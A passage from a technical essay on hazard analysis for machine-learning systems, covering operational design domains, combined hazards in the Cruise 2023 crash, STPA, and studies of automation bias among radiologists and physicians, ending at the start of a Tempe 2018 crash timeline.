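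where *ĉᵢ* is the estimate of condition *i* and *Dᵢ* is its permitted range. If the check fails, the system can refuse to start, return control to a driver or bring the car to a stop. BlueCruise, for example, checks the road against a map and requires visible lane markings on both sides, and its hands-free mode has limits on lane width and curvature.

The check can miss an exit because an estimate is wrong, for example when an old map shows an open road where there are now roadworks. Engineers can reduce these errors with better sensors or newer maps.

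A system can also fail to detect that it has left its operational design domain (ODD) because the ODD omits a condition that matters. Kaakai and colleagues' take-off model had this problem when its ODD left out temperature. Koopman and Widen argue that learned components are especially prone to it, since a model may not detect a feature that was unimportant in its training data. If few people in the data wore yellow, a detector might not recognize that someone in yellow is a construction worker directing traffic, or even that they are a person.

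A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images might catch the yellow clothing. It would help less with another of Koopman and Widen's examples, the yellow tape around an emergency scene. A model could correctly classify the tape as thin plastic that cannot damage the car without recognizing it as an instruction to keep out. The planner could then drive through it into a closed area. Robotaxis have dragged such tape down the street.

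Even a correct check of operating conditions can come too late, as in Koopman and Widen's example of a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast. Other departures from the intended operating conditions can be detected well in advance. In the Philadelphia crash, the first 45 mph sign stood about 1,590 metres before the crash site, or 49 seconds at 72 mph. A system that excluded work zones would have had time to return control to the driver in stages.

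### Does restricting use solve the problem?

The argument for restriction is strongest where the output is already correct, because there is no error for retraining to fix. After the Williston crash, NTSB pointed out that cars could already determine what type of road they were on, and recommended that manufacturers limit automated control to the conditions they had designed it for. If Tesla had enforced the condition in its own manual, the driver could not have used Autopilot's steering on US-27A. Restrictions can also take effect quickly. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to the whole fleet on the day of the incident, but was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall report in May.

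One objection to restricting a system's operating conditions is that the restriction covers only the conditions somebody has described. Ford's map kept BlueCruise on suitable highways, but its definition of "suitable" allowed a work zone with a lower speed limit. Waymo's approved conditions included fast roads that could flood. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. A month later, its cars in the Bay Area entered construction zones by a different route, through gaps between cones.

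Koopman and Widen conclude that safety should not be defined relative to a stated environment. They deliberately omit the usual limit to a defined operating environment from their proposed definition of a safety case, so a manufacturer could not excuse a crash by showing that the car had left its operational design domain (ODD). This rightly holds the manufacturer responsible, but it gives engineers no method for preparing for conditions they have not thought of.

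Restriction therefore works best for conditions that people can list in advance and a car can check reliably, such as the type of road. For other conditions, the car needs a cautious response that does not depend on identifying the exact condition. Waymo's construction-zone software does this by slowing the car when it detects that it *may* be in such a zone. How much caution is enough depends on the hazard, since the car in San Antonio also slowed down before driving into the flood.

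## Hazards that arise only in combination

Restricting where a car drives removes a dangerous condition from its surroundings. Some hazards instead come from several outputs or design rules inside the system, each harmless without the others. Let *a* and *b* be two of these, and let *a*₀ and *b*₀ be what could have stood in their place, such as a correct output or a better rule. Their contribution is a combined one if

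*H*(*a*, *b*) = 1, *H*(*a*, *b*₀) = 0 and *H*(*a*₀, *b*) = 0,

where *H* is 1 if a hazard follows and 0 if not. Almost every accident has several necessary causes once one includes the weather and other people, so the definition counts only outputs and design rules.

The simplest case is two errors that coincide. Suppose, with invented figures, that an emergency braking controller calculates the required braking only once, as *v*²/2*d*, and can tolerate a result up to 25 per cent too low. If the car underestimates its speed *v* by 10 per cent, the result is 19 per cent too low. If it overestimates the distance *d* by 10 per cent, the result is 9 per cent too low. Together, the two errors make the result 26 per cent too low, and the car hits the obstacle even though each estimate could have met its own requirement.

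Individually acceptable outputs can also conflict. Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy pilot who, as instructed, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile as a test. The weapons software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed, which would have suited combat. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

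In other cases, an output contributes to a hazard because the downstream rule that uses it is unsuitable. When a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in 1993, its software allowed reverse thrust only if each main landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons. A crosswind caused the aircraft to touch down on one side first, so it did not meet this condition straight away. According to Thomas (2018), the software worked as designed, but reverse thrust came nine seconds late, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died, and Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons.

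### An AND gate

Fault trees, one of the top-down methods, represent combinations with gates. An event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, and an event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. The tree below, with invented numbers, is for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A camera-based detector controls normal braking, and a separate radar system can brake in an emergency.

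| Event | Gate | Probability per approach |
|---|---|---|
| A: The detector misses the vehicle. | – | 0.001 |
| B1: The radar does not register the vehicle. | – | 0.002 |
| B2: The radar software discards the vehicle as a false alarm. | – | 0.008 |
| B: The radar system does not brake. | B1 OR B2 | 0.01 |
| The car does not brake at all. | A AND B | 0.00001 |

The last line multiplies 0.001 by 0.01, which is valid only if A and B are independent. The general rule is

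P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Now suppose that one stopped vehicle in 100 is under a bridge. The detector misses 5 per cent of these vehicles because they are in deep shadow, and the radar system ignores half of them because their echoes resemble the bridge's. If the overall rates of A and B stay the same, then

P(A and B) ≈ 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.000505 × 0.00505 ≈ 0.00025.

The car fails to brake 25 times as often as the tree predicts, almost always under bridges. Common-cause errors usually involve two sensors, but here an error coincides with a deliberate rule. The rule discards the same echo every time, so the 0.008 measures how often such echoes occur on the road. Leveson and Thomas point out more generally that software does not fail at random in the way these calculations assume.

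One event can cause the other. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected it to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A ventilation system should have removed the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the ventilation. An AND gate for "battery malfunctions" and "ventilation fails" would have multiplied two small probabilities, even though the second event was almost certain given the first.

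### STPA on one braking command

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks for inadequate control instead of combining failure probabilities. Its basic unit is a control loop. A controller, which can be software or a person, has a process model, which is its current picture of what it controls. A control algorithm uses this model to choose a command, an actuator carries out the command, and sensors return feedback that updates the model.

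The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control loops. The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways, applied here to a car's braking command:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires. | It gives no braking command with a pedestrian in the lane. |
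| It gives an unsafe command. | It brakes hard on an open road with another car close behind. |
| It gives the command too early or too late. | It starts braking when the car can no longer stop in time. |
| It stops the command too soon or applies it too long. | It releases the brakes before the car has stopped. |

The fourth step looks for causal scenarios that explain each unsafe action. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, arranges possible causes around the loop, including missing feedback, an incorrect process model, flawed decisions and poor communication with another controller. For the missing braking command, they could produce these scenarios:

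- Low sun blinds the camera, so the controller receives no report of the pedestrian.
- The report arrives, but the car underestimates its own speed and the controller calculates that it can brake later.
- The process model is accurate, but the algorithm waits because it expects the pedestrian to leave the lane.
- A remote operator connects, and the software hands over the braking before the operator is ready.

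Only the first two require a wrong output from perception or speed estimation. In the last, the software and the operator may each be following their instructions, so a search that started from component errors would probably miss it.

### From 103 scenarios to 55

In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) tested whether STPA could find the triggering conditions that must be identified under ISO 21448. They analysed one hazard, a driverless car getting too close to a pedestrian, and two behaviours that could cause it: not braking to a standstill, and leaving the lane toward someone nearby.

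They found 14 unsafe control actions and set aside two that involved errors by remote operators. The other 12 produced 103 loss scenarios. They removed the scenarios caused by faults in control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers, leaving 55. They described 18 triggering conditions for these scenarios, such as low sun and a dirty vehicle. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions. For each link between a condition and a scenario, they named the functional insufficiency that connected the two. For instance, low sun leads to late braking if the sensors are not robust enough against glare.

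The study shows that analysts can use STPA to trace a hazard systematically to conditions on the road, but its format suits single causes better than combinations. Each scenario contains exactly one unsafe control action, so a hazard that needed two would have no entry of its own. Removing the hardware faults also separates them from the insufficiencies they might combine with. Graubohm and colleagues suggest linking the discarded scenarios to a functional safety analysis. They also warn that if the analyst overlooks a hazardous behaviour at the start, all its causes will be missing from the analysis, and they leave open how to check that an STPA is thorough.

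Leveson and Thomas, who promote STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and more, with much less time and money. But Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, consider it too laborious for most software teams, which often lack safety experts. STPA can be less work than the older analyses and still be too much for ordinary software teams, since they seldom do those analyses either. Hong and colleagues had a language model draft parts of an analysis for an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under two dollars and helped them merge these into 50, but people still had to judge which ones mattered.

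### Searching for combinations in simulation

A computer can search for dangerous combinations that nobody has thought of, but the number of possibilities makes this difficult, since the search has to vary both the driving situation and the ML component's outputs. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, evolve the two separately. One population consists of scenarios, with features such as the road, the weather and the time of day, and the other consists of sequences of detector outputs. The program pairs members of the two populations, simulates each pair, and breeds new members from those that did best.

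The aim is to find the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations, which a runtime monitor could use. The boundary is a matter of probability, since the simulator moves pedestrians at random and similar inputs can have different results. For each pair the program estimates what share of similar pairs is unsafe, and scores it by

score = max(|*U* − 0.1|, |*L* − 0.1|) / 0.9,

where *L* and *U* are the ends of the confidence interval for that share. A score near 0 means that about 10 per cent of similar pairs are unsafe, the threshold chosen for the study, and that the estimate is precise. An interval from 5 to 25 per cent scores 0.17.

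The case study used Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The search replaced the real detector's output with up to two invented objects, each moving in a straight line across the camera image. A pair was unsafe if the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. Sharifi and colleagues ran every method ten times, and each run used about 1,300 simulations of roughly five minutes. The table gives the average number of clearly different pairs that each method found near the boundary.

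| Search method | Score below 0.03 | Score below 0.05 | Score below 0.10 | Score below 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two populations | 0 | 19.4 | 57.5 | 101.6 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 3.8 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 29.8 |
| Random search | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 17.0 |

Searching with two populations found about three times as many pairs as the genetic algorithm at the looser limits. At 0.03 it found none, while the genetic algorithm found a few. The two-population search covers more of the boundary but locates each part less precisely.

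Because the search generates the outputs itself, its results don't depend on a particular detector and remain usable after the detector is retrained. But the search may generate outputs that no real detector would produce. A distance of less than 1.5 metres is also not always dangerous in slow traffic. The study covers only one driving system, and Sharifi and colleagues do not try to explain why particular pairs are unsafe. To confirm a combined contribution, an engineer would have to rerun an unsafe pair with correct detections, then try the same wrong detections in other scenarios.

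### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A crash involving a driverless taxi from Cruise shows how a wrong output, a map error and a design rule can combine. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash at Cruise's request, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the findings. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

A pedestrian crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane to the left of the Cruise car. The car had detected and tracked both her and a Nissan approaching her. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but its planner checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph, having begun braking only a quarter of a second before, after detecting an unidentified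 object in its way.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by commanding the brakes 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the car would have had to react with no delay, though Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, treats this as a missed opportunity. Koopman's stronger criticism is that the car did not respond to earlier signs of danger, such as the pedestrian being stranded in the next lane with another car heading toward her.

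The car stopped on top of her, then moved off again less than a tenth of a second later. Its collision detection system had estimated the point of impact from the last tracking data. Just before the impact, the relevant lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the system classified a frontal collision as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but for this side collision the car's rules required it to stop in the outermost lane, out of traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software classified the position as unacceptable. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph and stopped when its wheel speeds no longer matched, without having identified a person underneath.

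| Contribution | What it was | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Side collision" | A wrong output | The car makes an emergency stop and stays there. |
| Lane edge in the wrong place | A map error | The car accepts its position and stays there. |
| Pull over after a side collision | A design rule | With a rule to stay put after hitting a possible person, the car does not move. |

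Exponent calls the first of these the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. Under the definition of a combined contribution, they count equally, because removing either would probably have kept the car still. The rule is the easiest to change. The software already treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person when it chose a response, so it could have kept the car stopped without recognising the pedestrian. Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote assistant's approval before moving, and that such a system must cope with map errors because they are inevitable.

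Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems. The remedy is an update to the collision detection software that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or 39 per cent, at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower. One crash is therefore compatible with the estimate, though more likely at the higher rate.

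### Can component-level classes capture interactions?

Leveson and Thomas argue that analyzing a system's parts separately cannot find hazards that arise only in combination. Separate analysis works only if each part behaves the same alone as in the system and there are no feedback loops. A detector in a moving car is part of a feedback loop, because its outputs affect where the car goes and therefore what the camera sees next. Classifying the Cruise car's outputs one by one would label both "side collision" and the lane edge as wrong, but whether either was hazardous depended on the other. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 outputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

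Component-level classes are only inputs to a system-level analysis, which Smith and colleagues left out of scope. Graubohm and colleagues combine the two levels. They use STPA to identify scenarios, then use functional insufficiencies to link those scenarios to conditions on the road.

This defence is reasonable, but it requires the component analysis to pass on outputs that look harmless. An engineer who kept only hazardous errors would drop a misplaced lane edge, because it may make no difference on most trips, and one who looked only for errors would never list the pull-over rule. It is safer to start with the hazard, in this case a car that moves with a person underneath it, and work back to specific questions about components. The collision detection team would then have to find out how often the software mistakes a frontal impact for a side impact, and the planning team would have to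 justify moving the car at all when it might have hit someone.

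## Hazards that pass through a human operator

In many systems, a person can review or override an ML output before it leads to a hazard. A radiologist sees a program's suggestion before deciding whether to recall a patient, and a driver watches an automated car and takes over if it makes a mistake. The person can stop a wrong output from causing harm, as a tracker or a second sensor can, but can also make a wrong decision despite a correct output.

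Analysts can sort these cases by asking whether the output was right and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | Justified reliance | Wrongful rejection |
| **Wrong output** | Over-reliance | Correction by the person |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, calls wrongful rejection "under-reliance". It also distinguishes reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude. People may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

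"Justified" describes the result, not the person's reasons. When a suggestion is right, a radiologist who accepts it without looking gets the same entry as one who checks it and agrees. "Correction" needs an extra condition when there are more than two possible answers, because someone can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a recovery only if the person ends up with the right answer.

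### Advice and supervision

A system that gives advice has no effect until a person decides what to do, whereas a supervised automated system acts unless the person steps in. A supervisor who does nothing therefore accepts the output, perhaps without knowing what it was. The operator in the Tempe crash, for example, had been looking away from the road. A supervising driver may also have only a second or two to respond, while a radiologist considering a system's advice can usually look again.

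Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) traces the idea to aviation research. Complacency is a related tendency to leave the work to the automation and stop watching it closely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained both as problems in how people divide their attention. People skip their own checks most often when they have a lot to do.

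Most of the experiments below test advice to doctors, so their results apply less to drivers, who have to notice an error while the car is already acting on it.

### What a reviewer adds to a good model

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and *r* the share of right outputs that they reject. If people always find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one,

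share of wrong decisions = *ea* + (1 − *e*)*r*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and that people accept 40 per cent of the wrong ones and reject 3 per cent of the right ones. Then 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0485, so 4.85 per cent of final decisions are wrong. In 10,000 cases:

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | 9,215 | 285 | 9,500 |
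| **Wrong output** | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The model alone would make 500 errors, and the model with a reviewer makes 485. The reviewer corrects 300 of the model's errors but changes 285 correct outputs to wrong ones. More than half of the 485 errors therefore began as correct model outputs, and an analyst who traced only the model's wrong outputs would miss them.

If engineers improved the model until only 2 per cent of its outputs were wrong, and people kept the same habits, 3.74 per cent of decisions would be wrong. The reviewer would nearly double the error rate. In general, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

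*e*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *e*)*r*.

This counts all errors equally, which is often unreasonable. If every wrong output were a missed cancer and every wrongful rejection led only to an unnecessary scan, the reviewer in the first example would cut missed cancers from 500 to 200 and cause 285 unnecessary scans, which most hospitals would probably accept.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured all four results in an experiment with 240 people who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Participants saw photographs and specifications of cars for sale, along with a language model's advice, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and it had been right in more than two thirds of those. Depending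 on how the advice appeared on screen, between 61.8 and 66.9 per cent of their decisions were right, compared with the 75 per cent they would have achieved by always agreeing.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A well-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. As RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes, they rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

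| Radiologists | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Only five of the radiologists were in the last group. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with unaided reading, so part of each gap may reflect help from the right suggestions. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far higher than in systems hospitals use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but its figures do not apply to routine screening.

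*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered recommendations. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

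About 70 per cent of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the training course may still have helped, but it did not fully protect the physicians from being misled.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' answers before showing them any advice, which makes it possible to distinguish following the advice from already agreeing with it. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. For each question, they then saw a language model's answer with the texts it cited, rated whether each text supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

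The results varied greatly with how the physicians rated the citations. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched in 77 per cent of cases if at least one citation seemed to support the model, and in 34 per cent if none did. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These last two groups are small, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing the model's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have rated its sources more generously. The study also had no group without citations, and some of the overall gain may have come from having a second chance to answer.

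### Rates with different denominators

Published rates of over-reliance range from under 1 per cent to well over half, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model contradicted it with a wrong one. That is 35 per cent of those cases but 2 per cent of all 736 decisions.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adopting a wrong prediction harmed pathologists' judgement in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. This rate is low partly because the model was wrong in only 120 observations; about 10 per cent of its errors caused this harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, reports that 38 correct judgements were overturned in 560 assessments, or 7 per cent. Time pressure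 left this rate unchanged but made the resulting errors larger.

In the formula above, *a* is a share of the wrong outputs only. An engineer who set *a* to 0.2 per cent for the lung pathologists would conclude that they caught almost every error.

### Right advice that people reject

Wrongful rejection attracts less attention, but it can do as much harm. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or written poor prompts, but they did not test either explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI raised doctors' scores, though doctors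 with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. People missed 3.9 per cent of the opportunities to adopt a right answer. The AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they were initially right, and that rate rose above 10 per cent when several AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

### When the program marks nothing

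A detection program also influences people when it marks nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten breast-screening readers examine 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the program got wrong. On cancers the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases.

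For healthy patients with a false mark, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21 to 39 per cent, possibly because they found the marks easy to dismiss. However, both changes would also follow if readers became less willing to recall patients in the second round, which is hard to rule out because the order of the rounds was fixed.

A program's false marks mislead some people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of the relevant scans as unremarkable without AI, but 23.3 per cent when the program falsely marked an aneurysm. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change.

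### The Swedish screening trial

None of these experiments measures whether a real programme does better or worse with AI. The best evidence comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and helped them detect suspicious findings.

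Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference could be due to chance. Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

This result is compatible with strong automation bias. Suppose the error rate did not affect how the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment responded to right and wrong suggestions. With 30 per cent of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, they would rate about 62 per cent of mammograms correctly. With 5 per cent wrong, they would rate about 77 per cent correctly, even though they still followed most of the wrong suggestions. In practice they might check suggestions less carefully if errors were rare.

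The Swedish trial therefore supports using that AI system in that programme. The trial measured the result of the whole process, including the change in how many people read each examination, so it does not show how often radiologists accepted the system's errors.

### Does skill fade?

The people who are supposed to correct a system need the skill to do the task without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that raised doubts about whether doctors keep that skill. Four centres began using software that highlights possible polyps during colonoscopy. In procedures without the software, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

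Zhou cautions that the two groups of patients differed and that adjusting for the differences may not have fully removed their effect. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used similar software. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

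| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for patient differences, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate was about the same before and after the AI period. For the experienced doctors, the estimated change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. Budzyń and colleagues had estimated 31 per cent lower odds.

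The studies also differed in that doctors in Poland alternated between procedures with and without the software, while researchers in Norway took it away. Doctors who expect help on most days might pay less attention when they work without it, even if they haven't lost any skill. For now, the Polish result is weak evidence of lasting harm, but it is a reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without the software.

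### False alarms, explanations and displayed confidence

Frequent false alarms lead people to reject outputs. Sánchez cites an evaluation of a sepsis warning model, already in use in hundreds of American hospitals, in which about 88 per cent of alerts were false. A doctor who ignored every alert would usually be right, but would lose the benefit of the model's correct alerts, which covered a third of sepsis cases. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* also warns that excessive alerts, or errors that doctors have seen, can make them reluctant to act on later outputs.

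After the eye-tracking study, the researchers advised vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Lowering a given model's threshold to catch more cancers also produces more marks, so vendors need a better model to follow the researchers' advice.

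Developers often add explanations to help people recognise errors, but the results depend on the task. Cohen and colleagues gave some participants visual puzzles with a missing panel to infer, and others logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI's answers were right 60 per cent of the time on both tasks. The table compares two additions to the bare answer.

| Addition | Task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
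|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Puzzles | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Probabilities | Puzzles | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Written explanation | Logic | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities | Logic | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy to 72.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for the answer alone, and participants did better than the AI. On the puzzles, the differences between the forms of help were not statistically significant. In a separate puzzle experiment, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. The results may differ between tasks because a reader can check a verbal argument step by step, but must solve a visual puzzle to know whether its explanation is true. Each group had only 20 people, so the contrast between tasks needs to be replicated.

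Mishra and colleagues found that explanations mainly made people agree with the model more often. With an explanation, participants followed right advice in 74.6 per cent of cases instead of 69.9, while their rate of correcting wrong advice barely changed. The researchers also showed some participants what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. These participants followed right advice more often, but their rate of correcting wrong advice fell from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. Seeing the separate conclusions changed behaviour only when the two agreed, although the researchers had selected the cars so that the model was no more likely to be right in those cases.

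Displaying confidence has a clearer rationale, because confidence varies from case to case. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which showing confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice. This helps only if the model is more often right when it is confident. The same paper describes a study in which hedged wording lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

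A system can act on a probability itself instead of leaving people to interpret it. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the puzzle task would have been 69.5 per cent if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its highest probability was well above the second highest, and kept the person's answer otherwise. People who saw the probabilities were accurate 60.5 per cent of the time. No participants used this rule, so it still needs a proper test.

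Another countermeasure, cognitive forcing, makes people think for themselves before they can accept advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that it may reduce over-reliance but requires more effort. Of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, seven reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance worse, and six reported no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the improvements may not apply to radiologists or professional drivers.

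### Whose error is it?

Blaming an operator for over-reliance will not prevent the next case if most qualified people make the same mistake, even though the operator had the authority to decide and often the means to check. Experience helps people resist wrong advice, but in Dratsch's experiment even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. People over-rely on human advice too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

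ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to address foreseeable misuse. This category suits a driver who falls asleep at the wheel better than a radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion, because the radiologist is meant to take suggestions into account. Salay and colleagues doubted that misuse was an adequate category even for drivers, because automation can reduce people's skill until they can no longer respond when needed, without anyone misusing it. They were discussing ISO 26262, but the objection applies equally to ISO 21448.

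Mishra and colleagues provide the best evidence that presentation matters. They randomly assigned people to different displays of the same advice and found that one display made them correct fewer errors. Presentation is only part of the cause, however, because participants who saw the plainest display still accepted 56 per cent of the wrong advice.

Over-reliance is therefore better treated as a property of the whole arrangement: the person, the task, the display and how often the model is wrong. Engineers can measure *a* and *r* for that arrangement by planting errors in a realistic trial, then check whether the system is safe at those rates. In Abbaspour and colleagues' hands-off driving example, only one classification error in 1,000 may cause an undesired event. A driver who let 40 per cent of the errors through would stop 600 of those 1,000, and other safeguards would have to stop 399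 of the remaining 400.

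## The 2018 Tempe crash, output by output

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to the car, a Volvo SUV, and employed an operator to supervise from the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reproduces enough recorded data for readers to follow the system's outputs from first detection to impact.

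The car was inside its operational design domain (ODD). Uber allowed tests at night and at up to 45 mph on this route, which its cars had driven about 50,000 times. Street lights lit the road, and the system reported no sensor faults. Herzberg was crossing about 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Signs directed pedestrians to it, but brick paving on the median beside the crash site looked like a footpath.

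### The last 5.6 seconds

Radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away. The later labels came from lidar. Each entry in the table applies until the next one.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
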